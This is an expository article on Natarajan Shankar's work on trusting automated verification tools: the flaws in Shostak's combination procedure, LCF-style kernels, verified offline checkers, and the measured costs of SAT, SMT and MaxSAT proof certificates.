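# Natarajan Shankar on trusting automated verification tools

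## Why the answers of verification tools need checking

Natarajan Shankar is a computer scientist at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California. He works in automated reasoning, the field that develops programs to construct and check proofs. In *Beyond QED* (2026), a talk on what makes a formal proof beautiful, Shankar recalled starting work in early 1982 on a complete machine-checked proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under Bob Boyer and J Moore at the University of Texas at Austin. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. He used Boyer and Moore's prover, had no precedent to follow, and thought he might well fail, but he succeeded. At SRI, he later wrote the Prototype Verification System (PVS) with Sam Owre and John Rushby, and the three introduced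 it in *PVS* (1992).

PVS is a verification tool, a program that decides or proves whether a formula, a design or another program has some stated property. People use such tools when a mistake would be expensive or deadly. Owre, Rushby and colleagues (1995), in *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures*, trace much of the design of PVS to their work on computers for life-critical flight control. But verification tools are themselves software, often large, and software has bugs. Since the 2000s, Shankar has asked what justifies trusting a tool that reports a design as proved.

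### What the tools do

A SAT solver takes a formula that joins true-or-false variables with *and*, *or* and *not*, and decides whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. Suppose a formula joins three clauses with *and*: *p or q*, *not-p or q*, and *not-q*. The last clause is true only if q is false. The first then requires p to be true, which makes the second false. No choice works, so the solver reports the formula as unsatisfiable. Many solvers work this way, following up forced values and, when none remain, trying a variable both ways. Shankar noted in *Little Engines of Proof* (2002) that they could by then handle problems with hundreds of thousands of variables and clauses.

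To check that two circuits always behave alike, an engineer writes a formula that is true for exactly those inputs on which they differ. If the solver finds such an input, that input is evidence that the circuits differ. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the answer amounts to a proof that the circuits agree on every input.

An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic and equality. Some inferences are tedious by hand even when they involve only equality. For example, if f(f(f(x))) = f(x), then applying f five times to x also gives f(x), for any function f. The standard method, congruence closure, groups equal expressions into classes. When a and b are in the same class, it also merges the classes of f(a) and f(b).

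An interactive prover such as PVS works in a much richer language, in which no program can settle every question unaided. The user supplies the main steps of a proof, and built-in decision procedures (programs designed to settle every question in a limited class) handle the routine ones. In a later paper also titled *PVS*, Shankar (1996) described this as a balance between automation and interaction. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) observe in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that theorem provers tend to be "large and ugly". They attribute this to the results of Gödel and Turing, which imply that no prover of bounded size is general enough, so its developers keep adding features until it proves the theorems they want.

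A verification tool is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every truth in the class it claims to decide. Neither property implies the other, since a program that always answered "not proved" would be sound and one that always answered "proved" would be complete. A decision procedure needs both properties, and it must also terminate, meaning it eventually reaches an answer on every input.

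### The Shostak case

Verification problems seldom keep to one theory. Rueß and Shankar (2001), in *Deconstructing Shostak*, give a small example that mixes arithmetic with an unknown function f:

f(x − 1) − 1 = x + 1,  f(y) + 1 = y − 1,  y + 1 = x

These three equations cannot all hold. The last equation gives x = y + 1, so x − 1 equals y and f(x − 1) equals f(y). The first two equations then give x + 2 = y − 2, or x = y − 4, which contradicts x = y + 1. Arithmetic alone cannot find the contradiction because it has no rule for f, and congruence closure alone cannot find it because it cannot do the arithmetic.

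Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen had published one way of combining the two in 1979. In their method, each theory keeps its own decision procedure, and the procedures pass each other equations between variables until one of them finds a contradiction or there are no new equations to pass. This can be slow, because the number of possible equations grows with the square of the number of expressions. Shostak (1984), in *Deciding Combinations of Theories*, proposed a single procedure that programmers could extend to a new theory with relatively little code. Each theory has to provide a canonizer and a solver. The canonizer rewrites every expression into a standard form so that equal expressions become identical. For example, it rewrites y + x + x as 2x + y. The solver turns an equation such as y + 1 = x into a definition, x = y + 1, that the procedure can substitute elsewhere.

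Variations of Shostak's algorithm went into PVS and at least four other verification systems (STP, Ehdm, STeP and SVC), but nobody had a correct proof that it worked. In 2001 Rueß and Shankar explained why by showing that the algorithm and every published variant were incomplete and could run forever.

The three equations above are their example of incompleteness. Shostak's original algorithm solves them to get f(x − 1) = x + 2, f(y) = y − 2 and x = y + 1. It correctly finds that f(x − 1) and f(y) must be equal, so it sets x + 2 equal to y − 2 and gets x = y − 4. It never compares this with the earlier equation x = y + 1, so it misses the contradiction. A slightly different set of equations, f(v) = v, f(u) = u − 1 and u = v, makes the algorithm run forever. It derives u = v + 1 and merges v with v + 1. Because v occurs inside v + 1, it then has to merge v + 1 with v + 2, and so on.

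Two small changes correct the algorithm. First, it substitutes each new solution into the expressions it has already stored. In the first example, x + 2 becomes y + 3 before the comparison with y − 2, and no value of y makes those two equal. Second, it creates no new mergeable expressions while it is processing an equation, which prevents the endless run. Rueß and Shankar gave proofs that this version terminates and is sound and complete.

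Shankar had missed the same errors himself. *On Shostak's Decision Procedure for Combinations of Theories*, which he wrote with Lincoln and Cyrluk in 1996, explained Shostak's method with minor corrections and a sketch of a correctness proof, but its algorithm was also incomplete and could fail to terminate. In *Combining Shostak Theories*, Shankar and Rueß (2002) remark that the flaws "went unnoticed for a long time" although many people had used, implemented and studied the method. They also refute another claim from 1984, that the solvers of separate theories can always be combined into one. Their way around this problem began with a suggestion Shostak made to Shankar by telephone in April 2001.

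After seventeen years of faulty arguments about Shostak's procedure, another proof on paper did not obviously settle whether the corrected version was right. Ford and Shankar (2002), in *Formal Verification of a Combination Decision Procedure*, therefore formalized the 2001 proofs and checked them in PVS. The check exposed gaps in the informal argument, which they filled. PVS itself had a Shostak-style procedure at its core, but the known defects did not make the check circular, because they could make PVS miss a proof or hang but not accept a bad proof. An unknown soundness bug could still have let one through.

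In *Shostak Light*, Ganzinger criticizes even the checked version. He credits Rueß and Shankar only with removing "certain sources of incompleteness" and finds their proofs somewhat hard to verify. He also objects to their definition of the special class of interpretations used in their completeness theorem, which he considers too restrictive. His counterexamples are theories that are not convex. In a convex theory, if it follows that at least one of several equations holds, then a particular one of them also follows. Arithmetic modulo 3 is not convex, because every x equals 0, 1 or 2, but it does not follow which. Ganzinger proved that without convexity a procedure of this type misses some conclusions that are valid under the ordinary reading of a theory. Shankar and Rueß thanked him in 2002 for pointing out limitations in their original definition. His criticism does not show a fault in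 the PVS check, which concerned the theorem as Rueß and Shankar had stated it.

### What a certificate would have caught

In all of Rueß and Shankar's examples, the tool fails to prove a true claim rather than proving a false one, and they call the soundness of Shostak's algorithm "reasonably straightforward". The practical damage is lost time. An engineer whose correct design fails to verify may look for a bug that does not exist, or add lemmas until the proof goes through by another route. The defects probably lasted so long partly because provers often fail on true statements for many reasons other than a defect in the prover, so one more failure attracts no attention.

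The distinction matters for any remedy that relies on proof certificates, which are records that a tool produces so that another program can confirm its answer. If an unsound tool reports a false statement as proved, any certificate it supplies must contain at least one illegitimate step, and a correct checker for a consistent logic will reject it. Certificates are good at catching this error, which is the dangerous one because the user would otherwise stop looking for problems.

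An ordinary proof certificate would have caught neither of the flaws that Rueß and Shankar found, because a tool that fails to prove a valid statement or runs forever produces no proof to check. A checker can still help with incompleteness if the tool has to support its negative answers with counterexamples. On the three equations above, Shostak's algorithm would have had to supply values for x, y and f, and any attempt would have failed the check because no such values exist. Their result is evidence against relying on reputation and informal correctness proofs, but it is a weaker argument for certificates than it first appears.

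A certificate also doesn't protect against proving the wrong thing. If an engineer leaves a condition out of the specification, the formal statement of what the tool is to prove, the tool may find a correct proof of a useless theorem. Appel and colleagues write that "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." This risk applied to their own checker, which dealt with machine code that comes with a proof of its safety. They first had to define in logic what the processor's instructions do and what "safe" means, and those definitions took 1,865 lines, more than the rest of the checker.

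### Older grounds for trust

The most common reason for trusting a verification tool is that many people have used it for years and its developers have tested it. Often this is the only reason available. Regehr, a computer scientist, points out on his blog that the vast majority of program verification tools emit no proof that anyone could check, so trust in them has to come from something else. Testing doesn't slow the tool down, and it exercises the whole program, including the parser and the user interface, where an error can do as much harm as one in the logic. But tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. Leroy (2016), in *Trust in tools*, cites a 2008 experiment in which Eric Eide and Regehr tested thirteen production-quality C compilers and found that each of them sometimes generated incorrect code, even though compilers are used far more than provers. The Shostak case is similar,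 except that experts had studied the algorithm as well as run it.

Robin Milner found a reason to trust a proof tool that does not depend on experience with it. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored its proofs in full, and by 1972 they were filling the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains how this can be safe. The prover has a data type for theorems, and the programming language's type checker ensures that a value of this type is either an instance of an axiom or the result of applying the logic's inference rules. A bug in the search code, which lies outside the small kernel that implements these axioms and rules, can waste time or cause a crash, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

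An LCF-style prover produces no certificate that can be checked separately, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel and the language around it. The approach also makes more work for people who write fast decision procedures, because a procedure's answer counts as a theorem only after the procedure has derived it again through the kernel's inference rules.

A prover meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if it produces a complete low-level proof that a small independent program can check. LCF discards such proofs. Paulson's example of a prover that meets the criterion is Coq, a proof assistant that routinely builds these proof objects. People often confuse the two ideas, and he insists that the LCF architecture is an alternative to the criterion rather than a way of meeting it. The attraction of de Bruijn's approach is that someone who distrusts the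 prover can write the checker, and then need trust only the logic and their own program.

Appel and colleagues built a checker in which everything a user had to trust, including definitions, came to under 2,700 lines, while comparable Java systems ran to between 50,000 and 200,000. They cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate their checker would contain about one, though a program short enough to read in full should have a lower bug rate than a browser.

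The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. In the notation Appel and colleagues started from, a fully explicit proof can be exponentially larger than one that leaves out what a reader could infer, but a checker that has to reconstruct the missing parts is no longer simple. They settled for somewhat larger proofs that store each repeated part only once. Paulson, who works in the LCF tradition, notes that Coq users have many tricks for keeping proof objects small, and that proofs have grown as fast as computer memory. He would add proof scripts that a person can read as a different kind of safeguard, because a legible proof sometimes takes an unexpected turn that reveals a wrong definition, an error that a kernel or proof checker cannot detect.

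Fontaine, Marion and colleagues combined the approaches in *Expressiveness + Automation + Soundness* by connecting an SMT solver that produces proofs to the interactive prover Isabelle/HOL. But the solver still has to produce those proofs, and Shankar wrote in *Trust and Automation in Verification Tools* (2008) that proof generation "could hamstring both the functionality and the efficiency" of the automation inside a tool. He proposed leaving the fast tools untrusted and having a verified offline checker confirm their results.

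## Shankar's proposal of fast untrusted tools and a verified checker

PVS illustrates the problem Shankar wanted to solve. He explained that it builds proofs from a few primitive steps. His explanation appears in a collection of statements about trust that Paulson, Kaufmann and Moore and other developers of provers wrote after a 2010 workshop. Most of the steps are small, but a few combine decision procedures with rewriting, which replaces an expression with an equal one according to a rule such as x + 0 = x. PVS also calls several external tools and trusts their results. The most complicated built-in step is the simplifier. Shankar's *Rewriting, Inference, and Proof*, a paper in Ölveczky's *Rewriting Logic and Its Applications* (2010), gives its size as around 4,000 lines of Lisp, and it relies on decision procedures that add nearly 4,000 more.

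To make the simplifier prove its results, a programmer would have to collect proofs from all these parts, fit them together, and keep doing so as the parts changed. This is the sort of burden behind Shankar's worry that proof generation could "hamstring" a tool. The worry is less convincing when applied to running time, at least for SAT solvers. Shankar himself cited a finding that solvers can write out their proofs with about 2 to 12 percent overhead, and that checking the proofs takes much less time than solving. He answered that other kinds of tools do not lend themselves to proof generation so easily. That is plausible for the simplifier, but he gave no measurement for it.

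The better argument is that producing proofs takes up developers' time. At the 2010 workshop, Mike Gordon, who developed the HOL prover, recalled a talk in which Leonardo de Moura, then developing the SMT solver Z3 at Microsoft, had called producing proofs a distraction for such solvers. According to the *Notes from final discussion* (2010) of the Workshop on Trusted Extensions of Interactive Theorem Provers, Gordon and Shankar agreed that de Moura changed Z3 rapidly and that having to produce proofs slowed him down. Shankar wanted to help such developers stay at the cutting edge. He also pointed out that Microsoft used Z3 largely to find bugs, and people looking for bugs don't much care whether the tool's proofs are trustworthy. If only a few of a tool's answers are used as evidence that a system is safe, it makes sense to check just those.

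A second way to make the tools trustworthy would be to verify them. Shankar called this "impractical in most cases" in *The Kernel of Truth*, the abstract of his talk at the same workshop, though Jared Davis had recently verified a simplified version of the ACL2 prover. Davis stacked eleven proof checkers of increasing sophistication and justified each by the one below it. Shankar objected that the leading tools change so fast that correctness proofs could hardly keep up. Certificate formats change more slowly, and many tools can share one, so a verified checker stays useful for longer. He compared this approach to translation validation, in which a program checks each translation a compiler makes, so nobody has to prove the compiler correct. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, made the same choice even with AI agents writing every proof and every line of code, and had the agents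 verify checkers and leave solvers such as Z3 untrusted.

### The parts of the scheme

Shankar used the term "verified reference kernel" in his 2008 abstract and shortened it to "V Kernel" on a slide in *Interaction and Automation* (Shankar, 2009). The diagram on that slide has almost the same labels as the one he published a year later for the Kernel of Truth.

The process starts with the frontline verifier, which can be almost any fast tool. A grant description on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists SAT solvers, decision procedures, model checkers, static analyzers and theorem provers. The tool works on a problem by whatever method its developers choose and returns an answer. It may also return information that helps confirm the answer, which Shankar's diagrams show as hints, certificates and proofs. Roughly, a hint is an intermediate result that makes the answer easier to confirm,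 a certificate contains enough for a checker to confirm it by fixed rules, and a proof spells out every logical step.

The offline checker then takes the problem, the answer and any help, and tries to confirm the answer. It must read the problem from the user's file, not from the tool. Philipp learned this from Sundance, an SMT solver that produces proofs. Users of such solvers can add assumptions and later withdraw them, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. When a file's only contradiction came from a withdrawn assumption, Sundance still reported "unsatisfiable" and supplied a proof. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the problem with the withdrawn assumption included.

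The checker can be trusted because someone proves, once, that whenever it accepts a certificate, a formal proof of the claim exists. Shankar defined what counts as a formal proof with a trusted kernel, a small proof checker for first-order logic and set theory that he estimated takes about 500 lines of PVS. The kernel does not need to run in everyday use, because the theorem guarantees that the formal proof exists without anyone having to construct it.

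Shankar's certificate format for rewriting illustrates the saving. Suppose a tool rewrites f(a + 0) to f(a). Its certificate has one entry with three items: the rule x + 0 = x, the place where the tool applied it (the argument of f), and the substitution of a for x. The checker substitutes a for x in the left side of the rule, checks that the result matches the term at that place, and replaces the term with a. It then compares the whole expression with f(a). A formal proof would have to derive a + 0 = a from the general rule, carry the equality outward through every surrounding function, and, in a longer example, chain the equalities together. Shankar was still verifying this checker when he wrote the paper.

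A failed check leaves the answer uncertified but doesn't show that it is false. The tool may have a bug, but the certificate may also be incomplete, or the checker may lack a rule or run out of time. The scheme therefore turns unsoundness into incompleteness, since a wrong answer from the tool goes uncertified instead of being accepted. The user can ask the tool for more detail, try another tool, or do without the result. Philipp follows the same principle, and a verdict of "not certified" in his system implies nothing about whether the result is correct.

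According to Shankar's 2008 abstract, the checker would contain a SAT solver "to support the robust and efficient checking of untrusted tools". He and Marc Vaucher had already verified such a solver in PVS. A small example shows the benefit of checking one solver with another.

### A worked example

The example is an illustration and not Shankar's own, though Philipp uses the same four clauses to explain a certificate format:

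1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

The frontline solver reports that no choice of values makes all four true.

Suppose first that the tool supplies a full resolution proof. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and joins what is left of them. Clauses 1 and 2 give x, and clauses 3 and 4 give not-x. Resolving x with not-x leaves the empty clause, which can never be true, so the four clauses contradict each other. The certificate lists these three steps and names the two parents of each. The checker only has to check that each step follows the resolution rule, so it can be a very simple program.

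Now suppose that the solver passes on just the clause x as a hint. The checker tests whether x follows from the other clauses by supposing that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true and clause 2 forces y to be false, so x must hold. The checker adds x to its list only after confirming this. With x true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. This contradiction completes the check. Following forced values in this way is called unit propagation, and it involves no guessing.

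Finally, suppose the solver passes on only its answer. Every clause has two parts, so no value is forced and unit propagation can't start. The checker has to search. It tries x false and reaches the contradiction between clauses 1 and 2, then goes back, tries x true, and reaches the one between clauses 3 and 4, which gives it the hint without the solver's help. This takes little computation with two variables, but the number of combinations doubles with each further variable, and on a hard problem the hints record what the first solver found in a long search.

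A checker that can do some reasoning needs less detailed certificates, which makes work easier for the developers of the fast tools. Most leading SAT solvers already derive clauses during their search and only need to write them down. Van Gelder, in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, describes a format that lists only the derived clauses and finds it easy to add to an existing solver. His explicit resolution proofs, which also name the parents of each clause, take up as much as 1,611 gigabytes. The idea also works outside SAT. *Practical Proof Checking* describes a system in which a trusted prover proves each step of an untrusted prover's output again, which is feasible because a single step is much easier than the whole proof.

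For an SMT problem, the checker also needs lemmas from the frontline SMT solver. For example, the assumptions a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b) contradict each other, but a SAT solver can't detect this. It treats a = b as a variable p and f(a) = f(b) as a separate variable q, and p and not-q can both be true. The frontline solver therefore supplies the lemma that a = b implies f(a) = f(b). The checker confirms the lemma by the rule behind congruence closure, that equal inputs give equal results. It can then add the clause *not-p or q*, and unit propagation finds the contradiction. The checker needs to recognize a correct use of the rule, but it doesn't need to search for the uses that will help.

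A false lemma fails this check. Suppose a buggy solver reports that f(a) = f(b) contradicts a ≠ b, and so produces the lemma that f(a) = f(b) implies a = b. The lemma is false when f squares its input, a is 2 and b is −2, so no rule in a sound checker will justify it.

Shankar was referring to these differences in detail when he wrote that his approach covers the range from proof generation to verified verifiers. At one end, a tool writes out a complete formal proof, which the kernel alone can check, much as under the de Bruijn criterion. At the other, the tool passes on nothing, so the checker has to solve the problem again and is itself a verified verifier. Different tools can fall at different points in the range, and Shankar expected to use certificates in most cases.

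### Is checking easier than solving?

Shankar described his approach as driven by the idea that checking is always easier than solving, but this isn't true in every case. Without help from the untrusted tool, the checker has to solve the problem itself, probably more slowly than the tool did. Even with help, it isn't always clear what a good certificate would contain. José Meseguer raised such a case with Shankar in 2010. A unifier is a substitution that makes two expressions identical, and anyone can check one by carrying out the substitution. But provers often need the most general unifier, and it is much harder to certify that no more general one exists. Shankar listed several ways to address this, including verifying the unification algorithm itself, which is the kind of work his scheme is meant to avoid.

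Shankar defends the checker's speed by saying that it works offline and nobody is waiting for it. Checking time depends heavily on the problem and on how detailed the certificate is. Van Gelder wrote a program that takes a bare list of derived clauses and searches for the missing resolution steps. Overall, it was 20 times slower than a checker whose certificates name the parent clauses. Philipp, whose certificates are detailed, checked 3,726 answers from Z3 in 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds that the original verification took. The results varied widely between programs, however, and for one of them the original verification took 75 seconds and the check took 545. Such a delay hardly matters for a safety certification that lasts months, but it could matter to someone in the middle of a long proof who builds twenty lemmas on an answer and learns the next morning that it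 failed the check.

Checkers also reject some correct answers. Van Gelder found valid proofs that the checker tracecheck accepts or rejects depending on the order of the parts of a clause. Its developers had apparently used it for years without noticing, probably because their own solvers never produced such proofs. Philipp rightly says that a wrongly rejected certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". But a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy the soundness theorem proved for a verified checker, so people still have to run a checker on real certificates to find out whether it is useful.

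The hardest objection to Shankar's proposal is that a checker with a SAT solver inside is a much bigger program than one that compares each step with a rule. Van Gelder, who called Shankar's project "rather far-reaching", argued that the chain of verifiers has to end in a program so elementary that people will trust it after reading it. He proposed that this program must be able to check a certificate of any length with a fixed number of storage registers, each just big enough to hold something like a position in the file. Explicit resolution proofs can be checked this way, and he considered writing a checker for them an undergraduate exercise. Several groups could each write one and inspect each other's work.

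Shankar would reply that nobody has to read the solver inside his checker, because a theorem establishes that it is correct. By 2010 he, Andrei Dan and Antoine Toubhans had developed a verified checker for the proof traces of PicoSAT, one of the solvers whose formats Van Gelder discusses. Van Gelder was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that the checkers for more compact formats were "beyond any hope of automated verification". Shankar's checkers are proved correct in PVS, which is itself one of the tools in doubt, so he proposed to generate all the formal steps for this one proof and have the small kernel check them.

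But Van Gelder's own experiments suggest a way to get most of the benefit without a solver in the trusted part. His untrusted search program reads the fast solver's compact list of clauses, finds the missing steps, and writes an explicit proof for the simple checker. If the program makes a mistake, the checker will reject the result. In the worked example, such a program would take the hint x and add that it comes from clauses 1 and 2. So the developers of the fast tool still have little to do, and the final checker never searches. The drawback is a longer certificate to store and read.

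## Verifying the checker and the cost of certificates

Anyone who trusts a checker because it has been verified is also trusting the tool that verified it. Shankar verified his checkers in PVS, which had at its core a version of Shostak's procedure, and that procedure went seventeen years without a correct proof. Verifying PVS in another prover would only mean having to trust that prover, so a scheme like Shankar's needs some point where this regress stops.

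### A SAT solver verified in PVS

The offline checker was to contain a SAT solver, so Shankar needed a verified one. In *The Mechanical Verification of a DPLL-Based Satisfiability Solver*, Shankar and Vaucher (2011) used PVS to verify a Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland (DPLL) solver, which assigns forced values to variables and guesses when none remain. Their solver also used conflict-directed backjumping, one of the optimizations that made modern solvers fast.

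*Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* (2011), which verifies solvers of the same family in Isabelle, has an example of backjumping. The formula includes these clauses:

1. not-a or b
2. not-b or c
3. not-e or f
4. not-b or not-e or g
5. not-c or not-f or not-g

The solver guesses that a is true, which forces b and c. It guesses d, which forces nothing. Then it guesses e, which forces f and g and makes clause 5 false. To find the cause, it resolves clause 5 with clause 4, which forced g, and resolves the result with clause 3, which forced f. This leaves *not-b or not-c or not-e*. The guess about d had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver drops it too, returns to the point where it had only a, b and c, and sets e to false. It can also keep the new clause to avoid the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

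A soundness proof for such a solver depends on invariants, statements that remain true at every step. Two of the invariants in the Isabelle proof are that the clause under analysis follows from the formula and that the current assignment makes that clause false. A third is that every forced value has a clause that forced it, since otherwise the analysis could get stuck. If the analysis reaches the empty clause, then by the first invariant the empty clause follows from the formula, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

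Shankar and Vaucher encoded their specification and key invariants in PVS types. A predicate subtype is a type restricted by a condition, such as the integers other than zero. If a function is declared to return that type, PVS generates an obligation to prove that every result meets the condition. In a dependent type, the condition can refer to another value. A type of solver states could, for example, pair a formula with a clause that follows from it. PVS would then require a proof that any function from one such state to the next preserves this invariant.

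They verified a high-level description of one solver and described the work as "a step toward" verifying an efficient implementation. The Isabelle work gives an idea of how much remained to be done. Proofs are much easier if a formula is a set of clauses, which cannot contain duplicates, but real solvers store lists, and keeping those free of duplicate clauses "may be intolerably expensive". Real solvers also sometimes restart their search and discard some of the clauses they have learned. Without limits on when it may do these things, a solver can loop forever on a formula of six clauses.

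### Where the regress stops

The V Kernel project description on Grantome allows untrusted tools to verify the checkers, provided that someone can certify the finished proof independently. PVS may therefore search for the proof with any of its procedures, even faulty ones, but the proof counts only after Shankar's 500-line kernel has accepted every step. Shankar did not want to require such detailed proofs for every answer from a fast tool. But each checker needs only one correctness proof, so it hardly matters if that proof takes a week to generate and check.

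This deals with the proof but not with the program that eventually runs. The PVS theorem is about a definition in the PVS language, and other software has to turn that definition into machine code. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) separate three claims that trust in a prover depends on: its logic is sound, its source code follows the logic, and the runtime executes the source code correctly.

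Milawa is Davis's stack of proof checkers, in which each checker justifies the next. According to Kookamara's web page *Milawa*, the first checker is short enough for people to verify by reading. The last is a full prover, which Davis used to find the soundness proofs for the earlier checkers. This is an example of the grant description's answer, since a powerful prover that nobody yet has reason to trust finds the proof and a simpler checker confirms it.

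Davis and Myreen then used HOL4, an LCF-style prover, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700 lines of Lisp in its kernel, the first checker, implement that logic. An ordinary Lisp system has at least 15 megabytes of source code, so they wrote their own runtime, Jitawa. It consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and a 200-line unverified C program that allocates memory and hands control to that code. They combined the results about the logic, kernel and runtime into a final theorem that every statement the kernel reports as proved when running on Jitawa is true.

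A user still has to trust the C program, some assumptions about C's input and output routines, the mathematical model of the x86 instructions, the processor, and HOL4. HOL4 is also a prover, so the question of how to trust a prover arises again. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* presents a prover for the same kind of logic that is verified down to machine code, but a prover also had to check that proof. Using a second prover still helps because HOL4 and Milawa are independent, with different logics and different code. For Milawa to accept a falsehood now, HOL4 would need an error that happened to hide an error in Milawa.

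The HOL4 proof also exposed two minor bugs in Milawa's kernel, an omission from a table and a missing check on the form of definitions. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either. Still, Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct and many careful people had read it, yet both bugs appear in the text of his dissertation. Van Gelder wanted the chain of verifiers to end in a program that people trust because they have read it, but the bugs in Milawa suggest that readers miss errors even under very good conditions.

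Verus, the tool that verified Philipp's fast checkers, relies on Z3. Philipp used those checkers to certify the Z3 answers on which their verification depended. This circular check alone would show little, since a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. But each certificate also had to pass a separate checker whose soundness proof Isabelle's kernel had checked without relying on Z3. The fast checkers' verification therefore depends on Isabelle and on the parts of Verus that translate programs into logic, most of which remain unverified.

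### Clausal proofs and hints

Shankar's claim that proof generation "could hamstring" verification tools is empirical, and most of the evidence comes from SAT solvers. The compact lists of derived clauses that Van Gelder described are known as clausal proofs. To check a clause in such a list, a program assumes the clause is false and works out the values this forces on other variables until it reaches a contradiction.

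DRAT, a 2014 format that became standard, also lets the solver record which clauses it has deleted, so the checker has fewer to look through. It allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a solver introduces a new variable z as an abbreviation for *x and y*. The clause *not-z or x* doesn't follow from a formula that never mentions z, but it is harmless because some value of z always satisfies it.

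A DRAT checker still has to search for the clauses that force values, and there may be millions of candidates. LRAT, introduced in 2017, removes this search by naming the clauses in the order the checker needs them. For the four clauses about x and y in that example, an LRAT certificate has two steps. The first adds x as clause 5 and names clauses 1 and 2. The second adds the empty clause and names clauses 5, 3 and 4. The checker looks up each named clause, confirms that it forces a value, and moves on to the next until one is false. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) traces these hints to an earlier format, GRIT, and credits LRAT with making an efficient verified checker possible in ACL2.

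At first, a separate untrusted program such as drat-trim read the solver's DRAT proof and worked out the hints. Van Gelder's experiments had pointed to this division of labour, but it doesn't reduce the work of finding the hints. Fleury (2024), in *SAT solvers*, notes that finding them is basically the same job as checking the proof and can take longer than solving the problem. Fleury, Pollitt and Biere therefore changed CaDiCaL, a leading solver, so that it writes the hints itself as it derives each clause. The solver's remaining overhead comes mostly from writing very large files to disk.

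### What certificates cost for SAT

Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, timed several checkers on three certificates, using the same machine. The smallest certificate shows that ten pigeons can't fit into nine holes with only one pigeon per hole. The other two prove bounds on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. The checker lrat_isa is by Peter Lammich.

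| Certificate | lrat_isa (verified) | cake_lpr (verified) | lrat-check (unverified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeonhole, 63 MB | 0.16 s | 3.23 s | 0.83 s |
| Ramsey, 276 MB | 0.76 s | 12.7 s | 2.84 s |
| Ramsey, 58.7 GB | no figure | 43 min | 10.8 min |

The verified lrat_isa ran faster than the unverified program, though it had the advantage of reading the certificates in a more compact binary form. Even the slower cake_lpr takes little time compared with the solver, which took 294 minutes to produce the largest certificate.

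Szeider's own checker reads the certificate as the solver produces it, so nobody has to store it. Because solvers delete most of the clauses they learn, the checker can discard them too. It checked a 491 GB certificate with less than 4 GB of memory. On the largest problem, solving and checking together took 347 minutes, 18 percent more than solving alone.

He also repeated the computation behind a theorem in geometry, that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The certificates came to 174 TB, and all of them passed. He estimates that checking took 21 percent as much processor time as solving. (A fault in an early version of his tool kept him from combining the results into one theorem.)

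The ratio of checking time to solving time varies a good deal. A problem about Keller graphs took Szeider 51 hours of processor time to solve and 199 to check. His checker needs about 15 times as much computing as Lammich's because it produces a theorem in the proof assistant Lean that other proofs can use. A user who wanted only a verdict could have got it with much less computing.

A verified checker need not be slower than an unverified one. On 65 certificates of up to 4.6 GB, Philipp's verified LRAT checker was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in his comparison, and with eight threads it took only 38% of the time. It can use several threads because the hints let it check each derived clause separately. It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr on the smaller certificates, but cake_lpr is verified down to its machine code, while users of Philipp's checker have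 to trust the Rust compiler. Verification slowed checking more in *model counting*, where a solver counts all the assignments that make a formula true. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) reports that its verified checker was typically about 3.5 times slower than an unverified prototype.

For ordinary SAT problems, then, Shankar's worry about efficiency has not held up. His worry about functionality is better supported. Fleury's verified solver IsaSAT set a variable to true if it never appeared negated in the original formula, which is a correct shortcut. Some of the resulting proofs failed the check in the SAT Competition because IsaSAT had meanwhile learned clauses in which the variable did appear negated. DRAT doesn't distinguish learned clauses from original ones, so a DRAT checker could not confirm the step. The answers were right,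 but the format could not express why. A developer in this position must give up the technique, find a longer justification for it, or persuade everyone to change the format.

### Harder problems and SMT

Certificates require more computation when a solver does more than decide whether a formula is satisfiable. A MaxSAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and its certificate has to show that no assignment does better. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) found that writing proofs added a median overhead of 19 percent, but for a tenth of the problems it made solving take more than 4.6 times as long. The checker finished 485 of 695 proofs within its time and memory limits, and the median check took 43 times as long as solving. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), where solvers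 balance several goals at once, checking took on average between 10 and about 30 times as long as solving.

Neither project tried to make checking fast, so these ratios will probably fall. Shankar worried more about the burden on the fast tool than on the offline checker, but in these results the burden falls on the checker. When checking takes 43 times as long as solving, an answer that took an hour to find takes almost two days to check.

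An SMT certificate has to record several kinds of reasoning. Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates that combine LRAT-style hints with steps for equality, arithmetic, rewriting and statements about all objects of some type. Some of these steps are easy to check. For example, suppose 2x + y ≥ 5, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2. The certificate records the multiplier Z3 found for each inequality, here 1, 2 and 1. The checker only has to multiply and add, which gives 5 ≤ 2x + y ≤ 4, a contradiction.

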